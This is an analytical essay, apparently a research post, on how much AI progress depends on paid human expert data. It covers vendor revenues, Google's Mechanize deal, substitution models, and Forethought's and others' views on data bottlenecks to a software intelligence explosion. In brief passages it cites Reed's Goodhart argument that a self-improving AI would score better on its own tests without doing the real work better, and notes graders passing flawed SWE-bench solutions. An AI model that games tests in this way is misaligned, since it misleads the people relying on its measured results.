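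AI companies are also doing more of the work themselves. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI is building its own human data team and runs a private platform for contractors called Feather, while xAI has advertised for AI tutors since it launched. Hiring experts directly keeps a company's plans secret and avoids the vendor's margin. Mercor's gross margin was 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A company that hired the same experts directly at the same wages could therefore get up to 1.5 times as many hours for the same money, before recruiting and management costs.

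Anthropic has relied more on outside suppliers. Kourabi and Patel think it works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a startup's first customer, probably because competition among suppliers keeps prices down. Google already owns programs such as Sheets and Docs, so it has less need to buy copies.

As in-house teams grow, vendors' revenue becomes a worse measure of how much human data the industry uses. If Mercor's sales fell next year, that could mean OpenAI needed fewer experts or had hired its own.

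### Google's deal with Mechanize

Patel's main market evidence on the podcast was that Google was paying "close to $2 billion" for the environment company Mechanize. He was citing a *Business Insider* report from early August 2026, which gave a somewhat lower figure. Four people told *Business Insider* that the deal would be worth more than $1.5 billion, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026). Mechanize had about 35 employees, and the talks were ongoing.

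Google planned to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff rather than buy the whole company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). The article also names Patel as an investor in Mechanize, so he had a financial interest in the company whose price he was citing.

The hiring was complete by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which cites a later *Business Insider* report. Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, and Mechanize was to continue under another chief executive. The final price remains unconfirmed.

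At $1.5 billion, Google would be paying about $43 million per Mechanize employee, far above the going rate for someone who writes coding tasks. The people Google hired work mainly on mid-training. Investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million earlier in the year, and Google's recent models had been weak at programming, so much of the price probably reflects how badly Google wanted to catch up.

Greenblatt distinguishes between buying data and studying it. Under that distinction, Google was mostly paying for researchers and their methods, so the deal supports his view at least as well as Patel's. Patel could reply that Mechanize's engineers are also experts and put their own knowledge of software into the environments they build. The distinction is much harder to apply to an engineer who designs a grader than to a doctor who grades answers.

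### Data spending compared with computing

Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments with OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development, which was on course to reach about $19 billion in 2026. The two figures suggest that data makes up about 5 percent of the combined cost. But they come from different companies, and Anthropic's covers only environments and is not known to have been spent.

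Greenblatt guesses that companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data, which would make data 5 to 9 percent of the combined total. The chief executive of Turing gives a higher estimate, that spending on data equals 10 to 20 percent of spending on computing. Contrary Research, which reports his estimate, warns that Turing sells data.

Contrary Research nevertheless uses the estimate to size the market. It starts with nearly $700 billion of investment by the largest American cloud companies, assumes half is spent on computing, and applies Turing's 10 to 20 percent to that half. The result is $35 billion to $70 billion a year, or 6 to 12 times the combined revenue of the companies in the table. In-house teams are unlikely to account for a difference that large. A better explanation is that much of the $700 billion pays for chips that serve customers rather than train models.

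The vendors' revenue gives another rough check. If all AI developers together spend three to five times as much as OpenAI on research computing, they spend $57 billion to $95 billion, and $6 billion of data would be 6 to 11 percent of that. The multiple is a guess, but the result is closer to Greenblatt's figure than to Turing's.

Greenblatt also says that spending on data isn't growing very fast. That is wrong for Mercor and micro1, but more reasonable for the industry as a whole. Surge, Scale and Turing together had revenue of about $2.4 billion in 2024, or $2.9 billion if Kourabi and Patel's higher figure for Scale is right. Growth from there to $6 billion in mid-2026 is roughly 45 to 60 percent a year. By comparison, OpenAI's research computing budget about doubled between 2025 and 2026.

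Greenblatt says that holding each company to about $100 million a year of expert-made data would slow progress by less than 25 percent. Meta spent $150 million with Surge alone in 2024, and Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year. AI developers were paying Mercor about $1.1 billion a year in the first half of 2026. The limit would therefore affect every leading company, and one that spent $1 billion would have to cut back by 90 percent. The cut would be smaller if much of that $1 billion paid for engineering, which Greenblatt's limit doesn't cover.

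### Can a small input be indispensable?

Patel agreed on the podcast that companies spend overwhelmingly on computing, but he compared data to oil, which is indispensable even though it accounts for only about 1.5 percent of GDP. Whether data is as indispensable depends on how well something else can replace it.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose that data is 5 percent of an AI company's spending and that "rest" stands for all its other inputs, such as chips and researchers. A standard formula, known as CES, for how much progress the company makes is:

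progress = (0.05 × dataᵖ + 0.95 × restᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Data, rest and progress all equal 1 at the start. When σ is 1, the inputs replace each other fairly easily and the formula turns into a simpler one, called Cobb-Douglas:

progress = data^0.05 × rest^0.95

If the company cuts its data by 90 percent, progress falls by 11 percent, to 0.1^0.05, or 0.89. When σ is 0.2, the inputs are strong complements, so each is of little use without the other. Here p is −4, and 0.1⁻⁴ is 10,000. The sum in brackets is 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95, or about 501. Raising this to the power −1/4 gives 0.21, so the same cut reduces progress by 79 percent.

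| Change in data | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 (strong complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by 50% | −3% | −5% | −13% |
| Cut by 75% | −7% | −13% | −48% |
| Cut by 90% | −11% | −31% | −79% |
| Cut to nothing | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Doubled | +3.5% | +2.6% | +1.2% |

The company starts with the same 5 percent share in every column. Greenblatt therefore can't show that data is unimportant from companies' low spending on it alone, because they might lose a tenth of their progress or most of it after a 90 percent cut.

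The oil analogy is also inconclusive, because progress stops in all three columns when data falls to zero, even where other inputs can replace most of it. Patel needs to show that a large but partial cut would be very damaging. Greenblatt's claim about losing the last two doublings of expert data concerns such a cut. Losing two doublings removes 75 percent of the data, which would reduce progress by 7 percent if substitution is easy and by 48 percent if data and computing are strong complements.

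The harder data is to replace, the less it helps to double the amount. If expert data is as hard to replace as oil, a company that already has enough gains little by buying more. This makes it harder to argue both that data is indispensable and that buying more of it explains most of the recent progress.

Patel's argument is stronger when computing power grows and data doesn't. A company with ten times as much of everything else but no more data would make only 2.1 times as much progress if σ is 0.2, compared with 8.9 times as much if σ is 1. Strong complements have to grow together, so companies might need more and more expert data just to make good use of their new chips.

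Greenblatt's 25 percent estimate doesn't require substitution to be very easy. For a company that starts with a 5 percent share and cuts its data by 90 percent, the loss stays below 25 percent as long as σ is above roughly 0.56. The company could also put the savings into computing, which would reduce the loss from 11 percent to about 7 percent if σ is 1 but would make almost no difference if σ is 0.2.

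All of this assumes that the company can buy as much data as it wants at the going price. Patel thinks it can't, and says companies spend more on computing partly because computing is easier to scale up. If good data is scarce, an extra dollar of it could be worth much more than an extra dollar of computing, and data's share of spending would understate its value. The founder who told Barber and Denain that only quality control was holding back revenue would presumably agree with Patel.

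Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which is still lower than you might expect if data were scarce and buyers were desperate for it. Competition could explain the low margin even if data is valuable, since customers can easily move between Mercor, Surge and Handshake.

### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test is still to train the same model twice, once with a lot of commissioned data and once with little. The team with less data should also get the money it saved and some time to find replacements, because substitution usually gets easier with time. Losing its oil tomorrow would put a city in serious trouble, but with 20 years' notice it could build electric railways. A company that lost its experts overnight might similarly struggle for months before its models learned to write good enough tasks.

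Price changes could also help estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between expert work and computing. If expert work became twice as expensive relative to computing and σ were 1, companies would use half as much of it relative to computing, and its share of spending would stay at 5 percent. If σ were 0.2, they would use only 13 percent less, and its share would rise to about 8 percent.

Computing gets cheaper every year, while an hour of a lawyer's time does not. If data and computing were strong complements, data's share of spending should therefore be rising. But data vendors' revenue has grown more slowly than OpenAI's computing budget. This is weak evidence for Greenblatt's view, because AI tools may have made each task cheaper to produce and the revenue figures leave out in-house teams.

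AI companies that suddenly lost a data vendor have had other vendors available. Several dropped Scale in 2025, and Meta stopped working with Mercor after a data breach in March 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). But Scale's former customers could go to Surge or Mercor, and Meta still owned 49 percent of Scale. These cases show that companies can replace one vendor with another, but they aren't a natural experiment on whether companies can replace the data itself.

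### What sellers say about their own product

Much of the public information about this market comes from people who profit from it. Foody wrote in the announcement of Mercor's $20 billion valuation that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it" and that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. That might be true, but Mercor's business depends on customers and investors believing it.

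The forecasts in Mercor's fundraising material deserve similar caution. According to 茄子's summary, Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46 percent next year and 56 percent in 2030. It also expects AI developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91 percent, as it sells more to banks and other large companies. Mercor has an incentive to predict a broader customer base because investors worry about its dependence on a few customers.

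Statements that don't help the seller are more useful as evidence. In the same announcement, Foody wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries exclude contractors, who cost far more. Still, even a company that sells human expertise evidently uses AI for a lot of its own work. This fits Greenblatt's claim that AI labour now does much of the work of producing training data.

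### Do followers catch up by copying data?

Patel also argues that companies behind the frontier catch up quickly because data is easy to copy. A leading company pays experts to teach its model a skill, and a follower then distils that skill from the model's answers. Followers can't copy a data centre this way, so if progress came mainly from computing, those with fewer chips should stay further behind than they do.

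The gap is short. The best evidence concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. The true gap may be longer, because companies also have unreleased models.

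But followers could be only three months behind without copying any data. If the computing needed for a given ability falls about 10-fold a year, as Ho estimates, it falls by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8, in three months. A company that used the same methods as the leader and a little over half as much computing would therefore be three months behind. With only a tenth as much, it should be a full year behind, and a three-month gap would need some other explanation. How much computing Moonshot uses compared with Anthropic or OpenAI isn't public, so the gap alone can't show that copying matters.

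Distillation also copies skills regardless of where they came from. For example, small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs acquired reasoning skills that R1 had developed largely through reinforcement learning. A developer that distils a frontier model benefits from the leading developer's experts, computing power and research, so it should catch up quickly whichever of these is the main source of progress.

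Chinese developers seem to buy data as well as copy it. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to environments played a huge part in improving two of their models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese AI developers as customers. This demand supports Patel's general view that data is valuable, but it weakens his argument about copying, because a company that could get everything it needed by distillation would have no reason to pay Surge.

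Amazon's position also fits the argument poorly. Amazon has plenty of chips and can afford any data on the market, yet its open model is further behind than Moonshot's. Amazon may be less willing to distil its competitors' models, which would fit Patel's account, or it may have put less research into the model.

The gap also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about twice Raschka's overall figure for the best open-weight model. If followers were mainly copying expert data, the gap should be smallest in fields that rely on expert examples, such as law and office work. It should be larger where a program can check attempts and a company can improve by running more of them, as is often the case in cybersecurity. The two estimates fit that pattern, but they come from different organisations using different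 methods. A better test would measure the gap in law, office work, mathematics and cybersecurity with the same method at the same time.

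## Whether human data will limit further scaling

Human data may be a small expense today, but it could still slow AI progress later if models come to need data that companies can't buy quickly or that nobody can write. This matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Forethought concluded in September 2026 that data shortages would slow such a speed-up but not prevent it.

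### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought divides shortages of data into three kinds:

- Quantity: the company needs more of what it already has, such as more coding environments of the same difficulty.
- Quality: the company needs better examples of skills its data already covers, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems.
- Coverage: the data leaves out a skill altogether. A collection of finished financial models in Excel, for example, doesn't show how anyone built them.

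OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. If it recorded their steps, it was paying to widen the range of work its training data covers.

Forethought thinks shortages could well delay the point at which AI systems match human AI researchers. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good research taste, and if RL keeps transferring weakly, companies may have to build environments for most parts of a researcher's job. This is a large concession, because Forethought's more confident claims apply only once AI systems have matched human researchers.

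It defines the point as when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Together, the AI systems and humans might then do ten times as much research as the humans alone. If labour accounts for about half of software progress and computing power for the rest, software would improve roughly three times as fast (10^0.5). This could lead to what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software while the supply of computing power hardly changes.

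### The amount of data

One objection is that AI would still need millions of trajectories for every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought replies that automated researchers would first invent a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. The learning method behind AlphaZero worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images and robot control.

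With such a method, collecting the data could be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the recordings would contain more than 300 years of experience of that job. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 670,000 hours. This is a huge amount for a system that learns as a person does, but it is fewer than one million hour-long trajectories. The reply therefore depends almost entirely on the new learning method.

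Forethought suggests several ways to make learning more efficient, including better training from scratch, better learning within a prompt, and synthetic data based on a little real data. It isn't sure that training from scratch will ever match people's efficiency, but it expects some combination to work. The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would work out how to achieve it within a year.

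Another objection is that AI progress has relied on exponential growth in training data, which can't continue because the stock of public text is limited. Forethought answers that software progress means getting the same ability with less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

That seems right, but a more serious, related problem is that some new methods help only when companies also train larger models on more data. Forethought suggests that software progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Without more computing power, progress accelerates only if r is above 1, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 would end the acceleration.

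Forethought accepts that this could "very plausibly" block an explosion, but fairly classifies it as a shortage of computing rather than data. Still, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain they could explain to a design whose advantage grows with scale, so the problem may be large.

### The human-quality ceiling

Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on human skill, and that stops working once models are better than the experts. Forethought calls the best data that a company can easily get from experts or their existing work the "human-quality ceiling".

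Suppose a company has a collection of essays that average 50 out of 100, and the best scores 90. Keeping only the top tenth might raise the average to 75, and keeping only the best essay would raise it to 90, but no filter can raise it above 90. Paying the best essayist to write more has the same limit.

Combining several people's judgements can be a little more accurate than relying on one person's. If three doctors are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. A model that learned from all three could therefore be more accurate than any one of them. Combining their judgements doesn't correct mistakes that all the doctors make.

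A model can go much further on problems that are easier to check than to solve. Suppose the best human programmer has written a routine that takes 10 seconds to run. A model writes 1,000 versions, and a program checks each one's output and times it. Most are wrong or slower, but one correct version takes 8 seconds. RL makes the model more likely to write code like that, so one of its next 1,000 versions might take 7 seconds. People only have to supply the task, the correct outputs and a timer; they don't need to know how to write the faster code.

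A model can also improve by thinking for longer. It might spend an hour on a problem it normally answers in a minute, then train on the better answer until it can produce answers of that quality in a minute. It can then spend an hour on harder problems and repeat the process. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. It uses a lot of computing power, and without a reliable way to check the answers, the model would also learn its own mistakes.

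For work like a legal brief, the limit becomes how well the best evaluator can assess the work, rather than how well the best writer can write it. A lawyer can probably recognise a better brief than any lawyer could write, so a model has some room to improve, but only until lawyers can no longer tell which of two briefs is better.

Forethought expects data quality to be harder to improve above the ceiling, because someone has to construct better data instead of extracting it from experts. It also notes that data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling, possibly without slowing progress, which would suggest the effect is small. That evidence is weak if it comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and any slowdown should be smallest.

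### Techniques that nobody has written about

The last possible bottleneck Forethought describes would arise if AI systems invented new research techniques. Today's models learned how Transformers work from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use the idea, as well as from the paper that introduced them. If an AI system invented a replacement for the Transformer, no such material would exist. AI systems doing research might then match people on existing techniques but fall behind them on new ones. Forethought calls the extra effort needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

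The AI system could write up its invention for the next model, but a few papers wouldn't be enough for a model that learns slowly. The system would need to produce a large, varied collection of text and code that uses the technique. Writing this collection would be affordable. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt put the price of Mythos at about $50 per million output tokens, so 10 billion tokens would cost about $500,000. Most of the cost would probably come from running experiments to check that the examples were correct.

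People face a version of this problem too, since nobody has ten years' experience with a new technique. Forethought expects AI to eventually become much better than people at learning new techniques, because thousands of copies can practise at once.

A reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter argues that good research taste has to keep up with a changing field, which requires learning from few examples. If so, accelerating progress may be impossible until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people. Forethought expects AI systems to match human researchers before then, by using their speed, numbers and constant testing to make up for learning less efficiently. Which view is right depends on how much good research relies on taste, which nobody has measured.

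### Is the handicap the same at every stage?

Forethought argues that these problems slow every stage of progress by about the same factor, so they don't stop it from accelerating. In its example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes each step 50 percent longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months. The second step is still four times as fast as the first.

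This could change if the handicap grew from one stage to the next. In the example, it would have to grow a lot, because the second step would be as slow as the first only if it took six times as long as it otherwise would. But the argument is fragile when the underlying acceleration is weak. Suppose the steps would have taken five months and four months without a shortage of data. If the shortage makes the first step 50 percent longer, that step takes seven and a half months, and the second takes just as long if the shortage makes it 88 percent longer.

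The handicap may grow. Forethought says that human experts can still help with examples and environments early in the explosion, so later stages would lack help that the first stage had. Checking may also take more resources. A computer can verify a proof far beyond human ability, but verifying an ambitious plan for training a model may require carrying it out.

The handicap could also shrink once AI systems learn efficiently from a few examples, because new techniques would then no longer cause special difficulty. Forethought also describes a scenario in which progress above the ceiling is faster than expected. In this scenario, data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, so past trends already include the slowdown, and passing the ceiling would end it. Forethought thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely.

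Equal handicaps are therefore a reasonable starting assumption, but they have not been established. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion, though this estimate is a judgement rather than the result of a model.

### Skills that need practice in the real world

An AI system that is superb at AI research might still know little about other work. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that getting good at most things takes practice, that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise, and that this data will come only from using AI throughout the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. An AI system improving itself in a data centre would get better at its own tests without getting much better at the work they were meant to represent.

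Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that replacing the missing data would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other jobs already lack this kind of data. Code is the product of programming, but a book about a president doesn't record what it takes to do the job. Training on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help if the relevant data didn't exist.

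Simulations could supply some practice, but Reed doubts that AI systems could tell whether the simulations were accurate. He says that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until a product reaches the market, because customers haven't yet made the choices that would reveal what they want.

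His experience with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, illustrates this. He spends weeks planning a strategy, and by about the fifth minute the other players have made it useless.

This is a strong argument that practice is necessary, but a weaker argument that it must take a long time. A quick learner who lost the first game might do well in the third, after a day and a half of play. Thousands of copies could also play at once and share what they learned. The need for practice would limit AI much more in work where each result takes months, such as developing a drug, or where there are few chances to try, such as negotiating a peace treaty.

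Reed and Forethought draw opposite lessons from evolution. Reed says that evolution needed varied real problems to produce human learning, so AI companies will need them too. Forethought points out that human learning works far beyond those problems, since a brain shaped by hunting on the savanna can also learn string theory. Unlike evolution, companies could also develop a learning method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as accounting software or a video game. Forethought has the better argument about transfer to new tasks, but life on the savanna gave direct feedback from the real world, which a data centre mostly lacks.

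In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also expected AI to improve mainly through use. He adopted Millidge's suggestion that AI agents might do many different jobs and bring what they learned back to a central model. Patel expected diminishing returns, because the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a lot and the next 1,000 much less. He thought AI might need another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as people do.

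Businesses may also refuse to share their data, since an AI system trained on it could help their competitors. Forethought expects many to accept a high price or an exclusive arrangement, in which the AI system trained on a firm's data works only for that firm. It gives an example of how this could fail:

Three companies in the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the third company takes $4 of that because it controls the only scarce resource. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they earned before. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and could have gotten $4 by not selling.

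Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because a firm that refused to provide its data would soon face a rival that had agreed to. Reed thinks data owners have far more power than they realise. Both views could be right if the owners use that power to get a good price.

### Learning on the job

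Greenblatt answers that a model doesn't need data about a workplace before it is deployed there, as long as training in enough varied environments has taught it to learn new work quickly. He would design these environments so that the model has limited resources and a mistake could leave it much worse off.

He thinks companies can also train for this skill directly. A model must learn a great deal to add a complicated feature to a large, unfamiliar codebase, and tests can show whether the feature works.

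This answers much of Reed's argument about missing data, because the model would collect the data as it worked, but it doesn't solve the problem of slow feedback. It also depends on whether learning to handle unfamiliar software prepares a model for unfamiliar people and institutions, which Reed and Patel disagreed about in August.

Making the learning last is a separate technical problem. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said in a September discussion hosted by Patel, which 张 summarised in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, that models begin to lose older, general abilities after a few hundred small updates based on one company's work, whether through supervised fine-tuning or distillation. RL changes the parameters less, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

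Less specialised learning from use already works to some extent. O'Neill described how the developers of Cursor's Composer test an updated version about every five hours, release it if it has improved and otherwise discard it. Millidge, another participant, said that developers eventually have to train a new base model because the old one stops absorbing updates. The participants expected this replacement cycle to shorten from months to days or even hours. If it does, a company could replace its models so often that forgetting would matter much less.

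### Patel's change of mind and other forecasts

Patel has since moved much closer to Greenblatt's view. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match or beat the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was at least the better part of a decade away.

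Patel's main reason was progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Patel thinks this kind of ability is even better suited to AI research. Mathematicians care most about new concepts, but AI companies mainly want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, so working through a long list of well-defined problems would be very valuable to them.

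He also cited signs that AI research was already speeding up. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker for the largest training runs, because a company can try only a few of them, while a computer can check a proof with little computation. Greenblatt said decisions about these large experiments are probably the hardest part of AI research to check, though he expects skills from smaller experiments to carry over fairly well.

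Patel also changed his view of data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still calls data a big part of AI progress, but says the improvements come from work that AI researchers can do, such as improving filtering and methods of making synthetic text. Automated researchers could then do it too. This is close to what Greenblatt told him in August.

Patel relied on his pretraining experiment with Han, which provides little evidence about whether automated researchers could replace the lawyers and doctors who help with post-training. He still thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything, but he has changed his estimate of how quickly AI research will fix that.

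In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and now works at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that a software explosion will produce extreme superintelligence within three years. He doubts that AI systems could make many years of progress with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data, and thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that they could. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent, and expects weaknesses such as poor sample efficiency to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is automated.

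| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| John Schulman, September 2026 | AI better than top experts at all work done on a computer | In 3 to 4 years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI better than people at every job, learning as it goes | Median around 2033 |
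| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The milestones differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. Erdil has also shortened his forecast. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu put general AI about three decades away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of such changes but worries that some forecasters are overreacting.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes a middle position. He expects models to become superhuman at AI engineering within a few years, which would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think the resulting models will be dramatically different in nature. If he is right, they would still have weaknesses like poor sample efficiency, and companies would still have to find data for each new skill.

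### What companies would buy

These views imply different things about how companies will spend on data. If Reed is right, they should spend more and more on covering one field after another, and pay businesses for records of real work. Demand for data in a field should continue even after models beat its experts on tests. Some AI companies might go into other businesses, because owning a business would be the surest way to get its data.

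If Greenblatt is right, spending on experts should keep falling relative to spending on computing. Companies would want a very wide range of environments, built mostly by AI, and only a small amount of data from any one job.

Forethought's account implies a less steady pattern. Companies would first spend heavily on data about AI research, perhaps including recordings of researchers' screens. That spending would fall once AI systems were better than the researchers. A rush to record ordinary work would follow, and AI companies that now promise never to train on their customers' data would start offering to pay for it. Erdil's forecast fits better with spending on computing and real-world data growing together for another decade or more.

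Programming should provide the earliest evidence, because models are already strong at it. Reed cites Mechanize's account of one engineer spending a week building an environment to correct one observed failure in a leading model. If companies still need people to do this for programming in a few years, even though code is easy to test and plenty of it is public, they will probably need them even more in other fields. If models take over the work, that would support Greenblatt's view about programming but would be much weaker evidence about medicine or sales, where results are harder to check.
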